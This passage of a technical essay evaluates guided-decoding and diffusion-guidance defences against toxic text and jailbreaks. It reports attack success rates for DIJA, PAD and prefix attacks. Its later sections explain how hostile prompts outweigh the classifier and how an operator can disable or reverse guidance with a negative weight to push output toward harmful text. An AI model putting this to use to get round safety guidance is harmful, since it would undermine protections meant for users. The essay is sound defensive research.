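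CAIF multiplies each candidate's probability by its toxicity score to the power of −5. This raises the probability of a candidate with a toxicity of 0.1 by a factor of 3,125 relative to one with 0.5. Ordinary guidance would use the fifth power of the non-toxicity score, which gives a factor of only 19. Sitdikov and colleagues got less toxicity and better perplexity with the steeper rule. But the rule also strongly favors some harmless words over others. It lowers the probability of a word with a score of 0.002 by a factor of 32 relative to one with 0.001, so a slight bias against a dialect could have a large effect.

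GeDi scores every possible next token at once, using a small language model that can write in a toxic or a non-toxic mode. Running this model once in each mode gives each token's probability under both, and Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into classifier scores.

DExperts uses two small models, an "expert" fine-tuned on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on toxic ones. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, combine them with the main model as

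$$\tilde p(v\mid x_{<i})\ \propto\ p(v\mid x_{<i})\left(\frac{p^{+}(v\mid x_{<i})}{p^{-}(v\mid x_{<i})}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose the main model gives *stupid* 40% and *late* 60%, the expert gives *stupid* 10%, and the anti-expert gives it 60%. At $\alpha=2$, the value Liu and colleagues used for toxicity, *stupid* falls to about 0.4%. The formula contains an implicit classifier. If both small models were perfect, the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's would equal the factor by which adding $v$ changes the odds that the text is non-toxic.

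PPLM changes the main model's activations rather than reweighting tokens. It feeds the top-layer activations to a small classifier and shifts the activations along the gradient of the classifier's score before the model predicts the next token. Its results vary widely between laboratories. Gehman and colleagues found a large drop in toxicity, but when Liu and colleagues retrained the classifier for a larger GPT-2, the toxicity probability fell only from 52.0% to 51.8%. A new method that outperforms PPLM may therefore have outperformed only a poorly configured version of it.

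More recent work targets harmful answers from chat models. Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues (2024), in *DIESEL*, start from a list of forbidden concepts in plain English, such as "violence and violent crimes". A small embedding model turns each concept into a vector. At every step, the program takes the five most probable next tokens, appends each to the answer so far, and computes a vector for the result. The safety score $g(v)$ of a token is 1 minus the highest similarity between that vector and any concept. The program picks the token with the highest value of

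$$S(v)=p(v\mid x_{<i})+15\,d\,g(v),$$

where $d$ is the gap between the best and worst safety scores among the five. With only two candidates, the safer one gains $15d^2$. If *stupid* has a probability of 70% and *late* 30%, a gap of 0.1 adds 0.15 and *stupid* still wins, while a gap of 0.2 adds 0.6 and *late* wins. One extra word probably changes the vector of a long answer less than that of a short one, so the reranking may weaken as the answer grows. DIESEL also has a cut-off. If even the safest candidate scores below 0.6, the program stops and refuses.

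DIESEL adds a bonus to the probability instead of multiplying by a likelihood, so it isn't an application of Bayes' rule. But Ganon and colleagues tested it on chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and against jailbreaks. DIESEL cut the success rate of the strongest attack on Llama 3 from 93% to 22%, as measured with Llama Guard 3. With DIESEL, the same attack still succeeded 35% of the time on Vicuna. Accuracy on three ordinary benchmarks fell by at most two points, and generation took 1.3 to 2.0 times as long.

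### The whole draft or only the prefix

Advocates of diffusion argue that its classifier can score the whole draft, while guided decoding can score only the text generated so far. This difference clearly matters for grammar. Diffusion-LM matched whole syntax trees far more often than FUDGE, even though FUDGE's classifier predicts from the partial text whether the finished text will meet the target.

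The evidence is much weaker for toxicity. CAIF is a good test because its classifier was not trained on prefixes. Sitdikov and colleagues guided GPT-2 Large with toxic-bert and generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They evaluated the results with a different classifier, trained on tweets.

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
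|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 43.1% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 40.0% | 32.6 |
| GeDi | 11.2% | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 7.5% | 32.4 |
| DExperts, choosing among 20 tokens | 6.4% | 20.2 |
| CAIF, choosing among 20 tokens | 3.3% | 15.0 |

CAIF did best even though it could score only the text generated so far, probably because it can recognise and reject an insult as soon as it appears. On very toxic prompts (above 0.75 on Perspective's scale), DExperts produced less toxic text than CAIF, but the perplexity of DExperts's text rose sharply.

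When harm depends on a combination of words, a classifier that reads the whole draft should have an advantage over one that reads only a prefix, but filling in several words per step weakens that advantage, as the *xx* example showed. An autoregressive model scores *sister's* only after it has written *Open your*, so its classifier can compare *Open your sister's* with *Open your own* before either is final. Diffusion's advantage is greatest when an early, innocent choice commits the text to something harmful much later, because the draft may already contain a tentative ending for the classifier to read.

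An autoregressive model could also produce a tentative ending by continuing the text a few times and scoring the results. Ganon and colleagues considered this kind of look-ahead for DIESEL but rejected it because of the computing time. A diffusion model that writes in blocks, however, drafts the text only as far as the end of the current block.

### Taking back a mistake

Lovelace and colleagues (2024) give a second argument for diffusion, which is that later denoising steps can correct small errors that guidance introduces, whereas an error in an autoregressive model affects everything after it. DIESEL has this weakness. Ganon and colleagues acknowledge that a token can look harmless when DIESEL picks it and become part of an unsafe sentence a few words later, at which point the program can halt but can't go back and change the token.

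Masked diffusion models that use the basic sampler can't revise tokens they have already generated either. *Think While You Generate* (Liu et al., 2025) describes a diffusion method that repeatedly identifies and repairs corrupted tokens, and reports better results on language modelling than masked methods without this planning step. However, corrupted tokens are those introduced by noise, so the model may not identify a fluent insult as corrupted. The ability to revise tokens also has a drawback, the update-forgetting that Kim and Do measured.

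Autoregressive models can also revise their output, given enough time. RAIN, one of the methods that Ganon and colleagues compared with DIESEL, searches through possible continuations, evaluates their safety and goes back to adjust the token probabilities. Going back helps only if the evaluation detects a problem. RAIN took 9 to 23 times as long as normal generation. On Llama 3, it cut the success rate of one attack from 61% to 25%, but that of another only from 93% to 92%.

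### Swapping the classifier, and swapping the model

Guided decoding shares the last advantage claimed for diffusion, that a developer can exchange the classifier without retraining the model. CAIF accepts ordinary text classifiers, and Sitdikov and colleagues found about 10,000 of them on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compared with 23 language models conditioned on a topic. FUDGE combines several requirements by adding their log-scores, as Diffusion-LM does. To adapt DIESEL, the operator edits a list of phrases. Even DExperts, which needs its own language models, can be adapted quickly. Liu and colleagues trained a version in about three minutes on one graphics chip, using about 650 toxic comments and a similar amount of non-toxic text, and it reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi.

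Guided decoding has the advantage when the developer wants to replace the language model. Yang and Klein point out that FUDGE's classifier works with any model that uses the same tokens. Liu and colleagues steered a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which revealed only the 100 most probable next tokens, and cut its toxicity probability from 51.5% to 11.1%. By contrast, a classifier trained on one diffusion model's noisy vectors doesn't work for another model with different vectors.

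### A diffusion plan for an autoregressive writer

Two hybrid systems provide the most direct comparisons on toxicity. In both, a classifier guides a diffusion process that plans the text, and an autoregressive model writes it. Diffusion Guided Language Modeling (DGLM), the 2024 system, works as follows:

1. A ready-made encoder, Sentence-T5, turns the prompt into a vector of 768 numbers.
2. Starting from noise, a diffusion model generates a second vector in 50 steps. This is the plan, and it stands for the meaning of the coming text. At each step, the gradient of a logistic regression pushes the plan away from toxicity.
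3. A small network converts the plan into eight vectors and gives them to the autoregressive model as if they were part of the prompt.
4. The autoregressive model writes the continuation in the usual way.

The steering ends before the first word appears, so the classifier never scores the text. The program adds a little noise to the finished plan. During training, the autoregressive model learned to rely less on noisier plans, which lets it correct small errors.

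Lovelace and colleagues tested DGLM on 5,000 neutral prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generating 25 continuations per prompt. They scored toxicity with Perspective and measured perplexity with the autoregressive model OLMo-1B. DAPT, in the second row, is GPT-2 further trained on clean text.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.383 | 25.4% | 34.4 |
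| DAPT | 0.269 | 9.1% | 24.9 |
| PPLM | 0.376 | 24.0% | 40.8 |
| GeDi | 0.243 | 5.1% | 170.5 |
| DExperts | 0.200 | 2.2% | 36.0 |
| DGLM, unguided | 0.355 | 21.8% | 28.8 |
| DGLM, guidance scale 5 | 0.182 | 2.5% | 30.7 |
| DGLM, guidance scale 10 | 0.135 | 1.3% | 33.5 |
| DGLM, guidance scale 20 | 0.101 | 0.5% | 38.2 |

At a scale of 10, DGLM beats DExperts on all three measures, using a simple classifier whose area under the curve is only 0.84. Lovelace and colleagues write that DGLM has lower perplexity than all the baselines, but DAPT's perplexity is lower than that of any DGLM setting. The table also leaves out CAIF, which had already beaten DExperts in a test by CAIF's developers.

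Much of DGLM's lead over DExperts exists before any guidance. Unguided DGLM has a perplexity of 28.8, compared with 34.4 for GPT-2, the base model for DExperts. Relative to these starting points, DExperts raises perplexity by 5%, and DGLM raises it by 7% at a guidance scale of 5, 16% at 10 and 33% at 20. At a scale of 5, where the increases in perplexity are similar, 2.5% of prompts still get a toxic continuation with DGLM and 2.2% with DExperts, although DGLM's average maximum toxicity is a little lower. The diffusion plan seems to improve the language model, but on these figures it isn't clear that steering the plan is much more efficient than steering the tokens.

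The results on sentiment favour DGLM more clearly. When the goal was negative text, DExperts reduced the share of positive continuations to 8.2%, with a perplexity of 61.7, up from GPT-2's 53.6. DGLM reduced the share to 6.8%, with a perplexity of 33.4, slightly below its unguided 35.6. Sentiment is a property of the whole text, which a plan should capture well. Very strong guidance lowered perplexity further but also made the continuations less varied, which suggests that the model was relying on stock phrases.

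DGLM's slowdown relative to GPT-2 shrinks as the text gets longer. DGLM took 7.4 times as long as GPT-2 to generate a guided text of 32 tokens, but 1.7 times as long for 256 tokens. These figures are consistent with each plan taking about as long as GPT-2 takes to generate 200 tokens, whatever the length of the text. DExperts took 3.6 times as long as GPT-2 at every length, so DGLM becomes faster than DExperts at around 80 tokens. However, Lovelace and colleagues trained the writing model on sequences of at most 96 tokens, including the prompt. If long answers need a new plan every 64 tokens, DGLM will take about 4.4 times as long as GPT-2 however long the answer is.

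Lovelace and colleagues merged the planner and the writer into one network in STAR-LDM. The model pauses after the prompt, refines a plan over 50 denoising steps and then writes. Its language model processes the whole prompt while denoising the plan, whereas DGLM's planner receives the prompt only as a single vector. The researchers extended GPT-2 Large from 770 million to 956 million parameters and trained the system on about 16 billion tokens of web text. To steer an existing chatbot this way, a developer would have to retrain it in the same way, but DIESEL attaches to a finished model.

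The toxicity test used 1,000 neutral prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 10 continuations for each. DExperts was the only other steered method tested. Lovelace and colleagues again measured toxicity with Perspective, and they measured perplexity with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They plotted the results at several guidance scales instead of listing them. They report substantially lower average toxicity than GPT-2 Large or DExperts at similar perplexity. At a guidance scale of 5, maximum toxicity also fell sharply, while the variety of three-word sequences stayed close to the base model's.

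STAR-LDM's maximum toxicity can't be compared with DGLM's because it was measured over 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25. Planning also adds time in STAR-LDM. Quality hardly improves beyond 15 to 20 denoising steps, and with that many, STAR-LDM takes about as long as GPT-2 XL, which has twice as many parameters as GPT-2 Large. STAR-LDM has not yet been optimised for speed.

### How fair the comparisons are

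The baselines for DGLM and STAR-LDM are old methods, from 2020 and 2021, running on GPT-2, a 2019 model that had no safety training. Differences in size matter less than they seem to. The large version of DExperts runs three copies of GPT-2 Large, which together have more than twice as many parameters as STAR-LDM, and the method worked just as well with small experts. Differences in training data matter more, because STAR-LDM learned from billions of tokens that were not in GPT-2's training data.

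Perplexity is an unreliable basis for ranking the methods. In the CAIF test, restricting DExperts to the 20 most probable tokens lowered its perplexity from 32.4 to 20.2, a larger change than the gap between DExperts and DGLM. DGLM has a separate setting for how strongly the prompt influences the plan, and raising it lowered perplexity on web text from 22.9 to 14.2, below the 17.2 for human text. The models that compute perplexity are also all autoregressive. This probably makes little difference to hybrids, whose words come from an autoregressive model too, but it may worsen the score of a pure diffusion model that writes good text in a less familiar style.

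Toxicity scores have the problems described earlier. Liu and colleagues reported a toxicity probability of 52.0% for GPT-2 and 12.8% for the large version of DExperts. When Lovelace and colleagues rescored the published texts for the 5,000 prompts they used, they got 25.4% and 2.2%, respectively. Most of that drop presumably comes from changes in Perspective. All three steered systems, DExperts, DGLM and STAR-LDM, also learned from comments that Jigsaw published, which resembles the loop that Hartmann and colleagues warn about.

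Liu and colleagues also had human raters compare continuations from DExperts and GPT-2 for 120 prompts. The raters judged DExperts less toxic only 10% more often than they judged GPT-2 less toxic. This is consistent with the automatic scores, because most single continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless with or without steering.

The most important method missing from the comparison is rejection sampling, which generates a text, checks it and tries again if it is toxic. Yang and Klein mention it as a correct but potentially very inefficient way to get text with a given attribute. It would be impractical for rhyming couplets, but toxic texts are much rarer than texts that don't rhyme. If 25.4% of prompts produce at least one toxic text in 25, and all prompts carry the same risk, only about 1.2% of texts are toxic, so rejection sampling would need an average of about 1.01 attempts per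 text.

The weak point of rejection sampling is the checker. If it misses a share $m$ of toxic texts, about $1.2\%\times m$ of the output remains toxic. By the same conversion, DExperts' 2.2% of prompts corresponds to about 0.09% of texts, and DGLM's best result to 0.02%. Rejection sampling would match DExperts if the checker missed no more than about 7% of toxic texts, and DGLM if it missed no more than about 2%. A 7% miss rate seems possible for open insults, but 2% would be hard to reach. The user also has to wait for the finished text, since the program can't show words it may still reject. Even so, a comparison with rejection sampling is needed to tell how much of the benefit requires steering.

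The comparisons also leave out safety-trained chat models. If a model already refuses most harmful requests, guidance has fewer harmful outputs to prevent, and those may be harder to prevent. DIESEL's jailbreak tests cover this situation for guided decoding, but the tests of DGLM and STAR-LDM don't. The toxicity tests on LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters, compare steered diffusion with unsteered diffusion or other ways of steering it, so they don't show whether an autoregressive model of that size would have done better.

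DiffusionGemma and its parent model, Gemma 4, would be a good pair for a fairer test. An experimenter could give both the same guard model, prompts and computing time, add rejection sampling for each, and have people judge the answers.

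## Testing guidance against hostile prompts and hostile operators

The comparisons with guided decoding mostly used neutral prompts, so they measured how well guidance prevents accidental harmful text. A hostile user looks for a prompt that makes harmful text the model's most probable answer. A hostile operator runs the model on their own machine and can remove guidance, so they don't need such a prompt.

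### How a prompt can outweigh the classifier

Bayes' rule is easier to follow here in terms of odds, the probability of harmful text divided by the probability of harmless text. If the classifier scores harmless text $r$ times as high as harmful text, guidance at scale $\gamma$ changes the odds to

$$\text{guided odds}=\frac{\text{odds given the prompt}}{r^{\gamma}}.$$

Suppose $r=20$. On an ordinary prompt with a 4% risk of harmful text, the odds are 1 to 24. Guidance at $\gamma=1$ reduces them to 1 to 480, a risk of 0.2%. Now suppose a hostile prompt makes harmful text 999 times as likely as harmless text. The same guidance reduces the odds to about 50 to 1, so the output is still harmful 98% of the time.

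| Situation | Harmful at $\gamma=1$ | Harmful at $\gamma=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, classifier favours harmless text 20 to 1 | 0.2% | 0.0005% |
| Hostile prompt, classifier favours harmless text 20 to 1 | 98% | 11% |
| Hostile prompt, classifier favours harmless text only 1.5 to 1 | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The table shows two ways for a prompt to defeat guidance. It can shift the model so far toward harmful text that the guidance is too weak, or it can lead to text that misleads the classifier. A higher scale helps against a shifted model. With a 20-to-1 classifier, the output becomes more likely harmless than harmful once the scale $\gamma$ exceeds 2.3. With the misled classifier, the scale must reach 17 to do the same, and at that scale a harmless sentence that the classifier scores 10% below another would lose five-sixths of its probability relative to the other.

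Misleading a toxicity classifier may take no skill at all, because $r$ is already close to 1 for politely worded harmful advice.

### The Safety-Aware Denoiser under attack

Yusuf and colleagues steer the model away from example texts instead of following a classifier. They tested this method on WildJailbreak, a public collection of hostile prompts, using DIJA and PAD, two attacks that other researchers had designed for diffusion models. They applied guidance during slightly more than the first quarter of the 64 denoising steps. The table shows the attack success rate on LLaDA-Instruct, the version of LLaDA trained to follow instructions, as measured by HarmBench's judge.

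| Other defence | DIJA | DIJA, with guidance | PAD | PAD, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5% | 57.4% | 45.6% | 29.6% |
| Perplexity filter | 12.2% | 11.9% | 41.3% | 37.7% |
| Reminder in the prompt | 60.8% | 58.9% | 15.6% | 11.8% |
| DiffuGuard | 51.7% | 50.9% | 46.4% | 30.2% |

Of the attacks that otherwise succeeded, guidance alone stopped about a third of those using PAD but hardly any of those using DIJA. Simpler defences did better. A short safety reminder in the prompt stopped two-thirds of the PAD attacks, and a perplexity filter, which uses a small autoregressive model such as GPT-2 to reject text that looks too unusual, stopped four-fifths of the DIJA attacks. DiffuGuard, which checks a draft and has the model rewrite unsafe parts, did little against either attack on this model.

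Neither of the simple defences worked against both attacks. The table doesn't include the filter and the reminder together, which would be the obvious simple combination to compare with guidance. The filter would probably also reject more harmless text in African American English than in standard English, because it is based on GPT-2, and Xu and colleagues showed that GPT-2 assigns much lower probability to text in that dialect.

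The results probably overstate the benefit of guidance somewhat, because Yusuf and colleagues report the best-performing configuration under each defence. The undefended model has no guidance settings to choose from, so this selection improves only the guided figure. With 500 prompts, the 2.1-point drop on DIJA would be smaller than its standard error of about 3 points. The 16-point drop on PAD is too large for sampling error to explain. Oddly, PAD succeeded more often against guidance plus the perplexity filter (37.7%) than against guidance alone (29.6%). Different settings or the filter's handling of rejected answers may explain this.

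Other models and prompts gave mixed results. On LLaDA-1.5, guidance reduced PAD's success rate from 43.6% to 29.0%, but on Dream it made almost no difference (15.4% to 14.8%). Guidance helped Dream more against DIJA, whose success rate fell from 61.7% to 54.8%. On AdvBench, a set of 520 plainly harmful requests, DIJA still succeeded against the guided LLaDA-Instruct 82.7% of the time. On HarmBench's own prompts, guidance raised DIJA's success rate on LLaDA-1.5 from 50.7% to 53.5%.

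Yusuf and colleagues conclude that guidance works best against attacks that depend on the early denoising steps. They also point out that guidance changes only the words the model writes, so a harmful aim in the prompt can survive. One of their DIJA examples is a request for a campaign against hiring disabled people. In the guided answer, the first objective becomes raising awareness of stereotypes, but a second remains, "Increase inclusion of able-bodied candidates in the workplace." Llama Guard labelled the answer safe, which Yusuf and colleagues consider partly wrong.

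The method's formula may contribute to the weak result on DIJA. As described earlier, the program multiplies each word's probability by $(p_{\text{data}}/p_{\text{unsafe}})^{\beta}$. For two competing words, this lowers the odds of the harmful one only if the negation set gives it higher odds than the model already does. Suppose the unsafe prediction favours the harmful word 9 to 1 and $\beta=1$. If the model gives the harmful word a 40% probability, its odds change from 0.67 to $0.67^2/9\approx0.05$, and its probability falls to about 5%. If a hostile prompt has raised the odds to 999, they change to $999^2/9$, or about 111,000, so guidance makes the harmful word even more likely. Guidance works much better when the competing harmless word never occurs at that position in the negation set, so its effect will vary from word to word.

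Retries make the remaining success rates more serious. If each attempt with PAD had an independent 29.6% chance of success, five attempts would succeed 83% of the time, compared with 95% without guidance. Both attacks are also older than the defence. A user who knows how the defence works and searches for prompts that defeat it would probably do better.

### What replaced the refusals

LLaDA-Instruct's safety training already handles plain harmful requests well. Without guidance, the model refused 87.4% of them on WildJailbreak, and HarmBench's judge classified 4.6% of the answers as harmful. With guidance, refusals fell to 6.6%, but the share of harmful answers barely changed, at 4.2%. The share of answers that were neither recognised refusals nor classified as harmful therefore rose from about 8% to about 89%. On AdvBench, refusals fell from 99.6% to 3.5%, and the judge classified no answers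 as harmful with or without guidance. Dream's refusals fell less, from 83.2% to 40.7% on WildJailbreak.

In an appendix, Yusuf and colleagues write that the model's style shifted from flat refusals to "topical engagement", meaning that it discusses the subject instead of declining. This can be a good outcome. In one published example, a PAD prompt asks for text encouraging violence, and the guided model writes a plan for discouraging violence.

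The method of counting refusals may exaggerate the change. A program searches each answer for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", so it misses refusals worded differently. It also counts any answer that begins with "Hello!" as a refusal. But a drop of 80 points is too large to dismiss without reading the answers.

A second judge, Llama Guard, gave less reassuring results. Adding guidance raised the share of answers it flagged from 4.6% to 11.8% on plain HarmBench requests with DiffuGuard also running, and from 0 to 6.0% on AdvBench with a reminder in the prompt. Yusuf and colleagues suspect that Llama Guard is reacting to the change in style, a weakness that Eiras and colleagues had demonstrated, but they acknowledge they can't rule out a real loss of safety without human labels.

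The negation set might explain part of the loss. For the attack tests, it consisted of 1,000 answers that a Llama model had given to HarmBench's harmful requests. Yusuf and colleagues call these harmful completions but don't mention removing refusals from them. Any refusals left in the set would push the model away from refusing, especially since guidance is active while the model forms its opening words. Searching the set for the same refusal phrases would be an easy check.

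Losing refusals matters even if the answers that replace them are harmless. An operator can easily count refusals, but someone has to read a long answer about a dangerous subject to judge whether it would help a person do harm. The attack tables also don't include how well the guided models answered harmless requests, so it isn't clear whether guidance made their ordinary answers vaguer too.

### Adaptive steering with remasking

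A different defence steers the model's activations and then rewrites suspicious words. Lee and Han (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, started with 5,763 prompts that LLaDA had answered harmfully. They paired each harmful answer with a refusal from a pool of 20 and averaged the activations over each group of answers. Subtracting the average for the refusals from the average for the harmful answers gives a direction $v$, and $\hat v$ is the same direction scaled to length 1. The defence then works as follows:

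1. During the early denoising steps, the program measures how far the activations $h$ at each masked position, and in the prompt, point in the harmful direction.
2. It removes part of that component:
$$h \leftarrow h-\beta\,\langle h,\hat v\rangle\,\hat v.$$
3. After the model has filled in the draft, the program measures each token in the same way, masks those above a threshold and has the model rewrite them, again with steering.
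4. It repeats the check until no token exceeds the threshold or it reaches a set number of rounds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\beta=0.8$. Activations with a harmful component of 3 lose 2.4, while those with a component of 0.1 lose 0.08. The correction is therefore large where the draft looks harmful and small elsewhere. The rewriting stage also lets the program revise words that a basic masked sampler would leave in place.

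The first version of the paper, from May 2026, reports a headline attack success rate of 0.64%, averaged over three attacks on one model, Dream, with one set of prompts, AdvBench. For LLaDA on the same prompts, the average fell from 44.0% to 31.1%, slightly worse than DiffuGuard's 29.0%. The abstract also claims that output quality stayed close to the original model's, but Dream, which had the best safety result, lost about two-thirds of its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, falling from 30.2% to 9.8%.

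In a later revision, Lee and Han add new experiments, each run three times, and a detector that uses the model's activations to decide when to intervene. The detector separates harmful from harmless drafts very well, with an area under the curve of 0.988 on LLaDA. The next table gives results for LLaDA. Its first three columns show attack success rates on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, averaged over two judges. The prefix attack and PAP are general attacks on chatbots. XSTest measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

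| Defence | Prefix attack | PAP | DIJA | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 6.2% | 85.5% | 11.5% | 82.5% |
| Reminder in the prompt | 63.7% | 0.2% | 88.4% | 84.6% | 80.4% |
| DiffuGuard | 14.1% | 9.8% | 76.5% | 17.6% | 12.7% |
| Adaptive steering with remasking | 0.7% | 4.2% | 63.4% | 13.8% | 73.0% |

Adaptive steering stopped nearly all prefix attacks and was the best defence against DIJA, though DIJA still succeeded in almost two-thirds of attempts. Steering caused few unnecessary refusals, which had been a risk because every safe answer used to build the steering direction was a refusal, so the direction might have separated refusing from answering instead of safe from harmful. Steering lowered the GSM8K mathematics score by 9.5 points but barely changed the MATH-500 score.

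The prompt reminder looks worse in these results than it did against PAD. It made LLaDA refuse 84.6% of XSTest's harmless requests and nearly doubled the success rate of the prefix attack. A reminder that works by making the model refuse almost everything would be useless in a product. The table's DiffuGuard figures come from a team with a competing method, and DiffuGuard's sharp drop on GSM8K may partly reflect poor settings.

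On Dream, the large gains disappeared in the revision. The average attack success rate on JailbreakBench fell only from 18.5% to 17.3%, and DIJA's average was 35.8% without the defence and 36.0% with it. The DIJA averages are a poor measure of how much harm the model produced, because they combine two judges that disagreed widely. Without the defence, Llama Guard 4 judged 64.3% of the answers harmful, while OpenAI's gpt-oss judged only 7.3% harmful. With the defence, Llama Guard 4's figure fell to 60.7% and gpt-oss's rose to 11.3%.

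An attack success rate can also be low because the model writes nothing. In the first version's tests, Dream with DiffuGuard gave an empty answer to 99.8% of the AdvBench prompts in one attack, and its attack success rate was 1.5%. Lee and Han therefore count empty and broken answers separately, as anyone testing a defence should.

In the first version, Lee and Han tested how much steering contributes by itself by removing parts of the defence. They used 50 prompts that LLaDA had answered harmfully, so the attack success rate without the defence was 100% by design.

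| Version of the defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 100% |
| Early steering only | 56% |
| Remasking stage only | 54% |
| Both, but no steering while rewriting | 66% |
| Full defence | 18% |

Early steering alone stopped 44% of the harmful answers, about as many as the remasking stage alone. The two stages together stopped 82%. Rewriting without steering seems to have been slightly worse than not rewriting, perhaps because the model tends to produce the same kind of text again, but the difference was only five prompts.

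The revision gives steering a smaller role. Under the DIJA attack on JailbreakBench, removing steering raised the attack success rate from 63.4% to 73.5%. Removing detection raised it to 84.0%, almost the same as having no defence. Steering accounts for about 10 points under this attack, and that benefit depends on detecting when to apply it. Lee and Han acknowledge that their tests may not cover attackers who adapt to the defence, languages other than English, or long contexts.

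### Removing or reversing guidance

All these tests assume that the operator wants guidance to work. An operator who doesn't can switch it off by setting the classifier's weight $\lambda$ in SSD-LM, or $\eta$ in the Safety-Aware Denoiser, to zero. Neither change requires training, data or special hardware.

A negative weight reverses the push. With the probabilities and scores from the first section's example, $\gamma=-2$ gives *late* and *stupid* weights of

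$$0.6\times0.95^{-2}\approx0.66,\qquad 0.4\times0.2^{-2}=10,$$

and the probability of *stupid* rises from 40% to 94%.

Han and colleagues say that one strength of diffusion is that people can guide its output toward "user-defined attributes" at generation time, but the mathematics also allows harmful attributes. Most of the experiments with particle steering and ILRR steered toward toxic text, and they showed that guidance works well in that direction. Yusuf and colleagues write that reversing the sign of their correction pulls the draft toward a set of examples instead of away from it. They suggest using this to design biological sequences with a known structure, but an operator could use the same formula to pull drafts toward a negation set of harmful texts.

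A better safety classifier is therefore also a better tool for steering a model toward harmful text, because both uses depend equally on separating harmful text from harmless text. Developers who publish a classifier or a negation set to help others make models safer have to take this into account. Reversing the guidance raises the probability of harmful text that the model can already produce, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

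Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) found in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* that steering can also weaken the refusals that a masked diffusion model learned in safety training.

Guided decoding has the same weakness, since whoever runs an autoregressive model also controls how it picks tokens. In both kinds of model, safety training comes with the weights, so it protects users unless someone deliberately undermines it. Guidance is a separate component, which makes it easy to update, but an operator can also lose it by accident, for instance by loading the model into software that has no guidance code.

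### Open weights and hosted services

The protection guidance offers depends on who runs the sampler. With open weights, which anyone can download, guidance protects against accidents and against hostile users of an honest operator's product, but not against a hostile operator.

In a hosted service, by contrast, users send prompts to a model on the provider's machines and receive only the answers. The provider can keep guidance running for every request, update the classifier in one place and block users who repeatedly try to get around it. It can also run a guard model on the finished text and reject input formats that ordinary users don't need. These measures don't change how likely guidance is to fail against a hostile prompt, but the user has to defeat it through the prompt alone and may have to get past several other defences.

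This advantage depends on which settings the service exposes. A user who can set the guidance scale is effectively an operator. Exposing the number of denoising steps is a less obvious risk, because a fast mode that reveals more tokens per step could weaken guidance even at the same scale, as in the earlier *xx* example.

Outsiders can't tell from the answers alone whether a hosted model uses guidance, because safety training, a hidden instruction in the prompt and a filter on the output can all produce similar refusals or harmless answers. To verify a provider's claim that guidance makes its model safer, an independent tester would need to run the same hostile prompts with guidance on and off while keeping every other defence unchanged. The tester would also need to run harmless requests, since the results for LLaDA-Instruct show that guidance can change most of a model's answers while barely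 changing the attack success rate.
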